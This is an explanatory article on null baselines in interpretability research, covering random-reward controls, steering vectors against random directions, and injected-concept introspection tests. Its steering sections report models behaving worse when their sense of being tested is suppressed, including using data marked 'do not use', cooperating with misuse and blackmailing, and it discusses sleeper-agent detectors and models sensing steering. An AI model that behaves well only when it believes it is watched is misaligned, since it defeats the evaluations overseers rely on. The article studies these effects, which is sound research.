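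These experiments show that a higher score after training on traces is weak evidence that the steps in those traces caused the improvement. They don't show that a model trained on correct traces gives answers independent of the steps it writes. To test that, a researcher would have to change a step in the model's own trace and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

### Gains beyond the random-reward baseline

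The table compares the gains from true and random rewards, in percentage points.

| Model and test | True | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 15.3 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| OLMo 2 early in pretraining, new arithmetic | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining, new arithmetic | 79.5 | 4.3 | 75.2 |

OLMo's gain at the end of pretraining clearly depends on correct rewards. For Qwen on the older benchmarks, the difference between correct and random rewards is small enough that luck in a few runs could account for much of it. But Qwen may have reached similar scores in different ways under the two kinds of reward. With correct rewards, its use of code rose at first and then fell as its answers in plain language improved, which did not happen with random rewards.

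An experiment with partly wrong rewards gives further evidence that correct rewards matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes how Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for some of the questions. Reversing 40 percent cuts the average signal to a fifth of its full strength, yet the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, still rose from 4.8 to 72 percent, compared with 75.9 percent when no rewards were reversed. When half were reversed, which leaves no signal on average, the model did not learn.

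Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one model family, adding random and format rewards as baselines, and using questions written after the model's training data ended. Researchers should also test the original model with its best prompt, so that they don't attribute to training a gain that a better prompt would have produced.

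The random-reward runs need the same number of steps and seeds as the real ones, and the comparison should use averages. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, provided that nobody uses correctness to decide when to stop or which run to keep. Reporting the best of 32 runs breaks this condition because it uses the test answers to choose the run.

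## Steering and introspection compared with random directions

Researchers can change a language model's behavior without training it by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Any large enough vector disturbs a model, whatever its direction. When a "refusal" vector makes the model refuse, researchers usually conclude that it works because of the concept it represents, but to test this they need to compare it with random vectors of the same length. Concept vectors usually have much larger effects than random ones. In one recent safety test, however, a vector for bookshelves changed a model's behavior about as much as a vector for being tested.

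### How a steering vector works

A steering vector is usually the difference between two averages. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, ran 416 harmful requests and 512 harmless ones through a model and saved the activation at the last token of each. They then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

What the two groups share cancels out. The vector should contain whatever leads the model to refuse, along with any other consistent difference between the groups, such as style or length.

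To steer the model, a researcher adds the vector to the activation h at one or more layers:

h′ = h + α v/‖v‖

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. α needs careful tuning because activations grow longer from layer to layer, so a push that is barely noticeable in a late layer can overwhelm an early one. A badly chosen α often produces incoherent text.

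Adding a vector to a model's activations can do damage even if the vector's direction means nothing. Most current models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer uses it. If a researcher adds a random vector half as long as the activation and at right angles to it, the sum is √1.25, or about 1.12, times as long as the original, so rescaling shrinks the original activation's contribution by about 11 percent. If the random vector is as long as the activation, the reduction is about 29 percent. Later layers also receive a large component unlike anything in training. These effects alone could change behavior that depends on careful reasoning.

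### Random directions of the same length

The standard control is a norm-matched random direction. The researcher draws a normally distributed random number for each dimension, which gives a vector g, and scales it to the length of the push:

r = α g/‖g‖

Adding the random vector r at the same layers and positions moves the activation as far as the steering vector does. If the steering vector changes the behavior much more than r does, the size of the shift can't explain the difference.

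One random direction is not enough for a comparison. It will be nearly at right angles to any particular feature, but a model has many thousands of features, and some will lie a little closer to it by chance. As in a permutation test, a single draw cannot give a p-value below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws. Testing the same direction on more prompts measures its effect more precisely but does not increase the number of draws.

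Steering at many layers makes the lengths harder to match. Skip connections carry each push forward, so the pushes add up. Vu and Nguyen found that refusal directions from different layers are often similar, so their pushes reinforce one another. But if a researcher draws a new random direction at every layer, the pushes largely cancel, as in a random walk. Over 50 layers, equal pushes in one direction add up to 50 times the length of a single push, compared with about 7 times for independent random pushes. Using the same random direction at every layer avoids this problem.

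### Refusal and a random plane

Vu and Nguyen's method rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them. They choose a plane that contains the refusal direction and rotate each activation's component in that plane to a chosen angle. They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 104 harmful requests, at every 10 degrees around the full circle. The models mostly refused at angles on one side of the circle and were much more likely to comply on the opposite side.

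They then repeated the test with a plane made from two random directions. Five of the six models showed little or no change in refusals. The behavior of the sixth, a small Qwen model, changed erratically from one angle to the next, and many of its answers were incoherent or irrelevant. These results support the claim that the refusal plane works because of what it represents.

Rotating activations in the random plane probably changed them less than rotating them in the refusal plane, though, because a rotation changes only the part of an activation that lies in the plane. In a model with 3,584 dimensions, a random plane typically contains √(2/3584), or about 2.4 percent, of an activation's length, so rotating that part changes a layer's input by at most about 5 percent. The refusal plane comes from directions along which activations differ strongly between prompts, so it probably contains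 more of their length. A fairer comparison would add random vectors of the same length as the changes the refusal rotation makes.

Researchers also can't use a random control to identify which concept in a steering vector causes its effect. A forum post, *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, describes steering a Qwen model toward the idea that software, not a person, is grading it. In a commenter's replication, the vector changed the model's scores on several character traits, while a random vector left them near their usual level. But another reader suggested that Qwen's training had linked the word "human" to honest and ethical behavior. If so, steering away from "human" could make the model behave worse regardless of what it represents about grading.

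### A random direction that changed stories

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a random direction that had a measurable effect. They trained a linear probe on a model's activations at the end of one story event to predict whether the next event would be social, such as a new alliance or a quarrel. They then used the probe's direction to steer OLMo 3.1, a model with 32 billion weights, as it wrote new stories.

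The control was one random direction at right angles to the probe's direction, scaled to the same length. Every condition had 100 stories with matching random seeds. The table shows the change in the average share of social events, in percentage points, at the two highest steering strengths. Without steering, the share was about 40 percent.

| Direction of the push | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
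| Toward social events | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Away from social events | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Random | −6.6 | −7.8 |

The random direction's effect was too large to attribute to chance differences between stories (p = 0.007 and 0.004). It was about 3 points at strengths 4 and 8 and grew at higher strengths. The probe's direction had a much larger effect. Compared with the random direction, pushing toward social events added 23.7 and 33.9 points, and pushing away removed 17.8 and 24.9.

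Those adjusted figures assume that the random direction shows what any push of that length would do. Strong pushes might generally make OLMo write fewer social events, in which case about a quarter of the drop from pushing away has nothing to do with the direction's meaning. Or this random direction might happen to point slightly away from social events, in which case reversing it would raise their share. Jung and colleagues tested only one random direction and only one sign, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. They call the single direction a limited control.

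Their pilot experiment on Gemma 4 shows that a direction can easily beat a random one without working as intended. At strength 8, steering Gemma toward social events and steering it away from them both lowered the share of social events, by 11.7 and 13.9 points. The stories became incoherent in 22 of 30 cases in one direction and 29 of 30 in the other, and in all cases at higher strengths. Steering with random directions of the same length did not make any stories incoherent.

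Gemma was evidently much more sensitive to the probe's direction than to a random one, but the effects did not match the direction's meaning. Jung and colleagues did not count this as a success because they required steering in opposite directions to have opposite effects. They also recorded how many stories became repetitive or incoherent. Few of OLMo's stories did, although steering toward social events at strength 32 left 7 of 100 stories with no recognizable events.

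### Suppressing a model's sense of being tested

Developers often test a model's behavior in staged scenarios, for example by giving it an opportunity to blackmail someone. A model that recognizes the scenario as a test may behave better than it would in real use. Some models write that they are probably being tested, which researchers call verbalized evaluation awareness. To find out whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, developers build a vector that represents the difference between tests and ordinary use, steer the model's activations away from the "test" end, and check whether the model behaves worse.

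Hua and colleagues (2025) ran a positive control for this method in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, testing it on a model with a known hidden difference in behavior. They trained the model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it was being evaluated but not when it was deployed. Steering suppressed the model's evaluation awareness and made it write code as if deployed. The method can therefore uncover a difference in behavior, at least one as simple as a coding habit.

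Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a steering experiment run before release. Anthropic suppressed several internal features and vectors related to evaluation while another model tested Claude in a wide range of scenarios, and compared the results with control settings. In general, the less often Claude mentioned being tested, the more often it behaved badly, though the trend was noisy.

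In one scenario, Claude had to train a model in a competition and had access to user data marked "do not use". Without steering, it left the data out. When Anthropic suppressed a feature for fake or suspicious content, Claude used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. However, no steering setting made Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave worse overall than unsteered versions of two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

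Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the trend. An internal representation of being tested might cause Claude both to mention the test and to behave well, or writing about the test might itself improve its behavior. Anthropic also examined 1,000 unsteered responses and found that the features predicted good behavior slightly better than chance, even among responses that didn't mention a test. Side effects of steering can't explain this result, but the features explained only a small part of the variation.

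Anthropic tested four evaluation vectors alongside random ones on Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. It steered all layers at once, at a strength of about a tenth of the typical activation norm in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength that kept garbled output negligible.

Anthropic tried four evaluation vectors. One, which contrasted tests with conversations, moderately increased misaligned behavior, while the other three and the random vectors had much smaller effects. Most of the increase was in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompt instructions. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misaligned behavior stayed near zero under every vector. Because the vector with the largest effect was the strongest of four, the fairest baseline for it is the strongest of four random vectors, not their average.

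Anthropic also checked whether steering had removed the model's awareness of being tested or only its mentions of it. It used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, on 50 tokens from each blackmail transcript. If any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test, the transcript counted as aware. Steering lowered the share of aware transcripts, but the share remained fairly high.

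That rule is vulnerable to multiple comparisons. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2 percent of tokens, the rule would mislabel 64 percent of transcripts as aware (1 − 0.98⁵⁰, for 50 tokens per transcript). Applying the same rule to ordinary conversations would show how much of the remaining awareness is real.

Even if steering has a real effect, that doesn't show that Claude behaves worse outside tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's suggestion that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. If so, the model would also do this in real use, and steering would remove a safeguard that normally works. Mowshowitz says this should not be hard to test. One way would be to count how often the model considers whether it is being tested in response to real attempts at misuse.

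Results from other models vary. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, steering again increased cooperation with misuse and had little effect on deception or power-seeking. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported a larger rise in deception than in earlier models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behavior. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness in open models that reason in writing significantly affected safety, but that the effect differed from model to model.

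### Control vectors from unrelated sentences

Random vectors are a weak baseline for such tests because they rarely resemble differences between real texts. In 2026 a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model. As a harder control, they built vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing or ethics. Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, describes the results but doesn't give the rates.

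One control vector came from the difference between "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top". In a blackmail scenario, this vector changed GLM-5's behavior about as much as one of the vectors designed to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering toward "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail. When steered toward "top shelf", the model did not blackmail anyone and often wrote that it was in a test. The team also tested the steered model on mathematics and software tool use to make sure steering had not broken it.

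Pushing in opposite directions along the shelf vector had opposite effects, so the vector would pass the test that Gemma's probe direction failed. It would probably also outperform random vectors. But these results wouldn't show that the concept of shelves affects whether GLM-5 blackmails people. The vector may overlap with a direction that matters for blackmail, perhaps through some association with "top" and "bottom". It may also contain incidental differences between the two sentences. Averaging over n pairs shrinks such differences by a factor of about √n, so a vector from a single pair keeps them in full.

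Steering also had irregular effects. The change in behavior sometimes reversed as the steering grew stronger. One vector could make GLM-5 mention tests less often and also behave better when it didn't mention them. Those two changes should not occur together if suppressing awareness simply exposed worse behavior.

These results don't refute Anthropic's, which come from different models, and the institute's team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real differences between tests and deployment. But the results show that having a larger effect than random vectors is not enough to attribute the change to evaluation awareness. The evaluation vector's effect would have to stand out from the effects of a large set of vectors built from unrelated sentences, and on GLM-5 at least one unrelated vector matched it.

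The team also tried vectors meant to make the model think the test has a different purpose, such as measuring its abilities instead of its safety. Early results suggest that these may work at least as well as vectors meant to hide the test. They need to be compared with the same unrelated controls, since a shelf vector could work just as well.

### Detecting an injected concept

The same technique can test whether a model can report on its own internal states. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added concept vectors to the activations of Claude models, told the models that researchers could inject thoughts, and asked whether they noticed one. Because he knew which concept he had added, he could check their answers. The best models named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time and almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

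The trials without an injection show that the models don't answer yes every time they are asked, but they don't show that the models recognize concepts, because the only alternative they test is no disturbance at all. A model might detect that something is abnormal without detecting what it is. Ordinary steering could then explain why it names the right concept, since a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" when it has to name something.

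*Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, a forum post, describes a mechanism of this kind. Some features in layers soon after the injection respond to a disturbance. Other features keep the model's answer at "no" until enough of these early features are active, then allow a "yes". The post also cites experiments in which random vectors and noise led models to report an injection.

Training can make models much better at the task. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report whether a vector had been added and which concept it stood for. The best model detected 95.5 percent of concepts that were not in its training data and named 71.2 percent, with no false alarms. The skill carried over to vectors made by other methods only if they pointed in directions similar to those used in training. These models had evidently learned to recognize a certain family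 of directions rather than disturbances in general. Lindsey's models had no such training, so they might have relied on something else.

The result also matters for safety tests that use steering, which usually rest on the assumption that a model can't detect changes to its activations. A model that could detect them might infer from the steering that it is being tested.

An experiment in September 2026 tested the anomaly account by adding random directions of the same strength as the concept vectors. Three models had to locate the injection, and they succeeded with random directions in only 0.84, 6.71 and 0 percent of trials. If the models detected every injection of that strength, they should have located random directions about as often as concepts. The result is therefore strong evidence against the simplest version of the anomaly account.

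A model could still detect an abnormal amount of activity along a familiar direction without recognizing the concept, because pushes of equal length don't disturb a model equally. Gemma's stories became incoherent when Jung and colleagues pushed along the probe's direction, but not when they pushed equally far in a random one. Later layers may respond strongly to directions that occur in ordinary text and only weakly to others. Such detection would also help explain why random vectors and noise triggered reports in other experiments, if the pushes there were strong enough.

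Researchers could separate the two accounts by strengthening the random directions until they change the model's predictions as much as the concept vectors do. They could also inject differences between unrelated sentences, like the one about shelves. If models locate these as often as they locate concepts, locating an injection shows only that they notice a disturbance. Evidence for introspection would then depend on whether they name the right concept more often than steering alone would make them write its name.

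## How to choose, run and report a null baseline

The bookshelf vector on GLM-5 would probably have beaten random directions, so a researcher has to defend the choice of null as well as the result. Several groups have proposed ways to do this. The most general proposal is *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, later revised).

### Four ways a finding can fail

The paper separates four kinds of failure:

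- Estimation error. The result depends on luck, such as the seed or the sample of sentences, or on running many tests without a correction.
- Misspecification. Even the best explanation of the permitted type fits the network poorly. A linear map, for example, can't capture a variable that the network stores non-linearly.
- Non-identifiability. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in Méloux and colleagues' tiny networks.
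- A mismatch between measurement and claim. A researcher measures one thing and claims another, for instance by treating a probe's accuracy as proof that the network uses the property.

A small experiment in the paper combines estimation error with a mismatch. The team passed 300 film-review sentences through a randomly initialized BERT and, at every layer, correlated the main directions of variation with whether the review was favorable. Some correlations passed the usual significance threshold without a correction for multiple comparisons, and a probe did better than guessing. A standard correction should remove the correlations, but the probe's success would still look like a finding unless it was compared with results from other random networks.

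Ordinary statistical practice addresses estimation error, and null models address much of the mismatch. Neither helps researchers choose between explanations that fit equally well.

### Explanations as estimates

To show why, the paper treats an explanation as an estimate, like a poll's estimate of public opinion. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations and a measure of error. The questions might be what the network outputs after particular swaps of its activations, and the permitted explanations might be all its possible circuits. The error of an explanation e is then

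L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's prediction for q)

where D measures the disagreement. The best explanation has the lowest L. If even that value is high, the researcher has permitted the wrong kind of explanation. Interchange intervention accuracy fits this scheme. It is 1 − L when the questions are swaps and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

The paper's smallest example is a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher tests possible circuits by setting everything outside them to 0, then A alone, B alone, and both together all reproduce the output. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

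Intervening on each unit distinguishes the candidate circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0, so this test rules it out, and the matching test on B rules out the circuit with only A. Only the circuit with both units fits both results. Without these interventions, the researcher can accurately report only that either unit is enough. A comparison with random networks would not have helped, because the circuits with only A or only B both describe something the network really does.

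In large networks, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. The paper recommends more targeted interventions when a network has redundant pathways. If a flexible method, such as a large probe, can fit the same data in many ways, the paper recommends narrowing the set of permitted explanations.

Its reporting steps follow from this view. Researchers should state what they are explaining and on which inputs, how large the remaining error is, whether other explanations fit equally well, how much the result varies, which nulls they tested, and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal. They don't have to write out the mathematics, but they should be able to say what choices they made.

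### Proposals for particular methods

Heap and colleagues found readable latents in random Pythia models. They call for routine randomized baselines in work on sparse autoencoders, and for measures of how abstract a latent is. Their design, which combined several kinds of random network with a noise control, is a good example to follow.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* sets out a protocol for people who propose a new SAE design. They should train the three partly random versions on the same data with the same settings, and evaluate them on every metric they use to argue that the SAE has learned meaningful features. The frozen decoder should use random directions with the same covariance as real activations, which make a harder baseline to beat than evenly drawn directions. They should also run several seeds where feasible, and interpret the gap on each metric separately instead of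 reporting one pass or fail.

Barez and colleagues propose a protocol for all research on the internal workings of networks. Under this protocol, researchers choose baselines such as random directions, principal components, single neurons and supervised probes before applying a method. When they remove a component to see whether a behavior depends on it, they also remove random components of the same size.

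*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum test for circuit explanations. An explanation fails if it still holds after the labels or the weights are randomized. The paper also calls for methods to be shown to work first on networks with a known mechanism. Tracr can produce such networks by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer.

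### A procedure

These proposals and the tests in earlier sections suggest the following steps.

1. State the claim so that it could be false. "The model represents deception" is too vague. "The trained layers add information about deception that the words alone don't give" can fail.
2. Name what would be absent if the claim were false. In this case it is the contribution of the trained layers. The text, the word vectors and the architecture would all still be there.
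3. Choose a null that removes that and as little else as possible.
4. Fix the test statistic before looking at the results, and decide how large a difference would matter.
5. Repeat every selection step inside the null. A researcher who reports the best layer, token position, steering strength or seed of the real model has to pick the best one in each null draw too.
6. Draw enough nulls that one unlucky draw is unlikely to change the verdict. With 1,000 draws, an estimated p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of only about 0.007.
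7. Report the difference from the null in the original units, the spread of the null and the p-value.
8. Run a positive control, a case where the structure is known to be present. If the method misses it there, a failure to beat the null means little.

Researchers probably neglect the fifth step most easily, because choosing a layer feels like part of setting up the experiment. If 32 layers gave independent results and none had any real effect, the chance that at least one would pass a threshold of 0.05 is 1 − 0.95³², or 81 percent. The remedy is to treat the maximum as the statistic. If S(ℓ) is the score at layer ℓ of the real model and S_b(ℓ) the score in null draw b, the comparison is between

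T = max over ℓ of S(ℓ) and T_b = max over ℓ of S_b(ℓ)

You et al. use this form for pairs of layers in two models and apply the same shuffle to every layer. Separate shuffles would break the link between neighboring layers and make the best null score too high, which would hide real effects.

The table matches common claims to nulls and lists what has to be equal for the comparison to be fair.

| Claim | Null | What has to match |
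|---|---|---|
| Training follows an unusually low-dimensional path | Random walk with drift; training on shuffled labels | Step sizes, number of snapshots, weight decay |
| A network's layers learned a property | Re-randomized networks that keep the trained word vectors | Probe, training examples, choice of layer |
| A probe reads a property instead of memorizing inputs | Random labels, fixed for each word or position | Label frequencies, repeated items in the test data |
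| SAE latents reflect what the model learned | SAEs trained on re-randomized models | Dictionary size, sparsity, share of single-token latents |
| An SAE's score depends on its own training | SAEs with frozen random parts | Data, settings, number of active latents |
| A network runs an algorithm | The same search on an untrained network; a rule the model plainly doesn't follow | Flexibility of the map, network width, new names in the test |
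| A circuit is special within its model | Random circuits from the same model | Number of edges, replacement activations |
| Two models share a geometry | Shuffled pairs of items | Sample size, choice of layers |
| An ability starts at a certain model size | Many seeds at every size | Data, training steps, scoring rule |
| Correct rewards improved reasoning | Random rewards | Steps, seeds, prompt, rule for stopping |
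| A steering vector works through its concept | Random directions; vectors from unrelated sentences | Length, layers, number of vectors tried |

### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team has a language model with 32 layers and a set of conversations, each labeled deceptive or honest. The team trains a linear probe on each layer and tests the probes on 600 new conversations. The best probe, on layer 19, is right 71 percent of the time.

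The team wants to claim that the trained layers add information about deception. As a null, it makes 199 copies of the model that keep the trained word vectors but have random weights everywhere else, with the same mean and variance as the originals. It trains and tests the probes on each copy in the same way. At any single layer, the probes on the copies average 66 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points.

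| | Layer 19 in every network | Best layer in every network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Average of the random copies | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| Difference | 5.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Copies that score at least 71.0% | 1 of 199 | 28 of 199 |
| p | 2/200 = 0.01 | 29/200 = 0.145 |

The left column is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems, because the team picked layer 19 for the trained model's high score there and then scored the random copies at the same layer. When each copy is scored at its own best layer, about one in seven does as well as the trained model, and most of the 5-point advantage disappears.

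Shuffled labels would have been the wrong null, even if each shuffle had also taken the best of the 32 layers. The shuffled probes would average about 50 percent, and the best layer perhaps 54. None of 199 shuffles would come near the observed 71 percent, so p would be 0.005. That would show that the conversations contain clues to deception, which was not in doubt, but not that the trained layers add anything.

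The team runs a positive control to find out what the test could have detected. In 50 further random copies, it adds a direction to the activations at layer 19 whenever the conversation is deceptive. To reach p = 0.05, a network has to beat the tenth-highest of the 199 best scores, which is 71.9 percent. The test detects the added signal in 47 of the 50 copies when the signal is strong enough for an average accuracy of 75 percent at that layer, but in only 11 when the average is 70 percent.

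The result is therefore evidence against a strong signal but gives little evidence about a weak one. A fair report would give the accuracy of 71 percent, the average best score of 69.7 percent for random copies, the p-value of 0.145 and the results of the positive control. The team could then choose the layer on one set of conversations and measure accuracy on another, so that which layer it reports no longer depends on a lucky test result. It would have to do the same for the random copies. Even a low p-value would apply only to this trained model, because the 199 copies show how random networks vary, not how a second training run would turn out.

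### Objections

Random networks do compute something, which is one objection to using them as a null. Heap and colleagues accept this. An SAE may describe that computation correctly, so a readable latent in a random network need not be a mistake, but it can't be evidence of learning. Most researchers who report readable latents want to know what a model learned, and comparing the trained network with a random one shows how much training added. For a claim about the architecture itself, the random network is part of what is being studied, so the null has to be something else, such as random input vectors.

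Nulls can also be too weak or too strong, as Binder and colleagues argued about randomized upper layers. No single null avoids this, but several together can show where an effect comes from. In the invented example, the probe beat shuffled labels but not random weights, which suggests that the effect came from the text and the word vectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests using saved versions of the model from partway through training. These are strong nulls because the structure may already have formed by then, so a finding that fails to beat one may still be real.

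The paper exempts exploratory work meant to produce hypotheses, and studies of what people understand from an explanation. That seems right, provided that researchers then test the hypotheses on new data. Someone who notices a striking latent among 100,000 has selected it because of the passages that drew attention to it, so reusing those passages in a later test would bias the result in its favor.

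Null baselines matter even for tools that only have to work, because researchers measure usefulness too, and a benchmark without a null can mislead them. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly when a trigger appears. The detector was a single direction, computed from activations on contrasting pairs such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. It ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers' explanation was that the two groups lay so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, good detection is no evidence that the direction stands for danger or deceit. The detector still works as an alarm for that one model, but the explanation matters to anyone who wants to use it on a model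 whose bad behavior is less conspicuous. A comparison with random directions would have shown how much of the success was specific to the chosen one.

### What null baselines cost

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the compute required is a weak reason to skip a null baseline, even for large models. Shuffling labels or rotating the activations at one layer requires no retraining and at most one extra pass through the model. Randomizing one block of layers also takes little compute. Estimates of uncertainty can reuse saved activations, and the test is valid with any number of draws from the null.

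The cheapest nulls don't suit every claim, however. A linear probe can undo a rotation completely. If Q is the rotation, x the activation and v the probe's weights, then

vᵀx = (Qv)ᵀ(Qx)

so a probe on the rotated activations can reach the same accuracy as before. Rotation is a good null for claims about individual neurons, because it keeps all lengths and angles but removes whatever was special about the original axes. For the deception probe it would be useless, and shuffled labels would be too weak. The team needed 199 random networks and 6,368 small probes, which is more work but still involves no training of the language model.

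Some nulls require training. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end GPU to train each SAE. At that rate, three partly random baselines with three seeds each would take about 108 hours, compared with 36 for three runs of the new design. Null runs of reinforcement learning or pretraining can take as much compute as the original experiment. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their full protocol may require too many resources for large studies.

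With three null runs, ranking the real result against them can't give a p-value below 0.25, so the researcher has to judge the result by how far it is from the null runs compared with the differences between runs. A researcher can also run a compute-heavy null many times on a smaller model, although the results may not carry over to the larger one.

### How often researchers use them

Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability studies include a null baseline. Leavitt and Morcos listed the lack of concrete null hypotheses among the field's problems in 2020. Barez and colleagues still list missing baselines in November 2026, and say many papers leave out comparisons such as random activations. The nearest count is in *Position*, a 2026 paper on causal claims that audits ten interpretability papers. It checks whether they state their causal assumptions, not whether they use nulls,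 and the ten papers are not a random sample.

Counts from neighboring fields suggest that adequate controls are uncommon:

- *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 reports on open-weight language models. Only 19 of 73 claims, or 26 percent, came with a comparison that held model size and training data fixed. AI models did the coding, and a third model had to settle 33 of the claims, so the figure is approximate.
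- *Beyond Correctness* (2026) audited 25 published comparisons in machine learning on tables. For one type of claim, 1 control met all three of the audit's requirements, 11 failed at least one, and 6 had too little description to judge.
- Another 2026 paper titled *Position* reviewed the use of interpretability methods in genomics. Nearly half of the studies relied on looking at the results and judging whether they made sense, and most reported only one to three successes.

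Conferences ask for less than these proposals do. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has a 16-item paper checklist with one item on error bars or significance tests for the main results, but none on null baselines. The team in the invented example could have satisfied that item with an error bar around 71 percent. The *Call for Papers* for BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, encourages but does not require random baselines and effect sizes in a special track for reproducing earlier results.

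No AI laboratory appears to have published a rule requiring null baselines for its interpretability results, although Anthropic compared its evaluation vectors with random ones when it tested Claude Opus 4.6.
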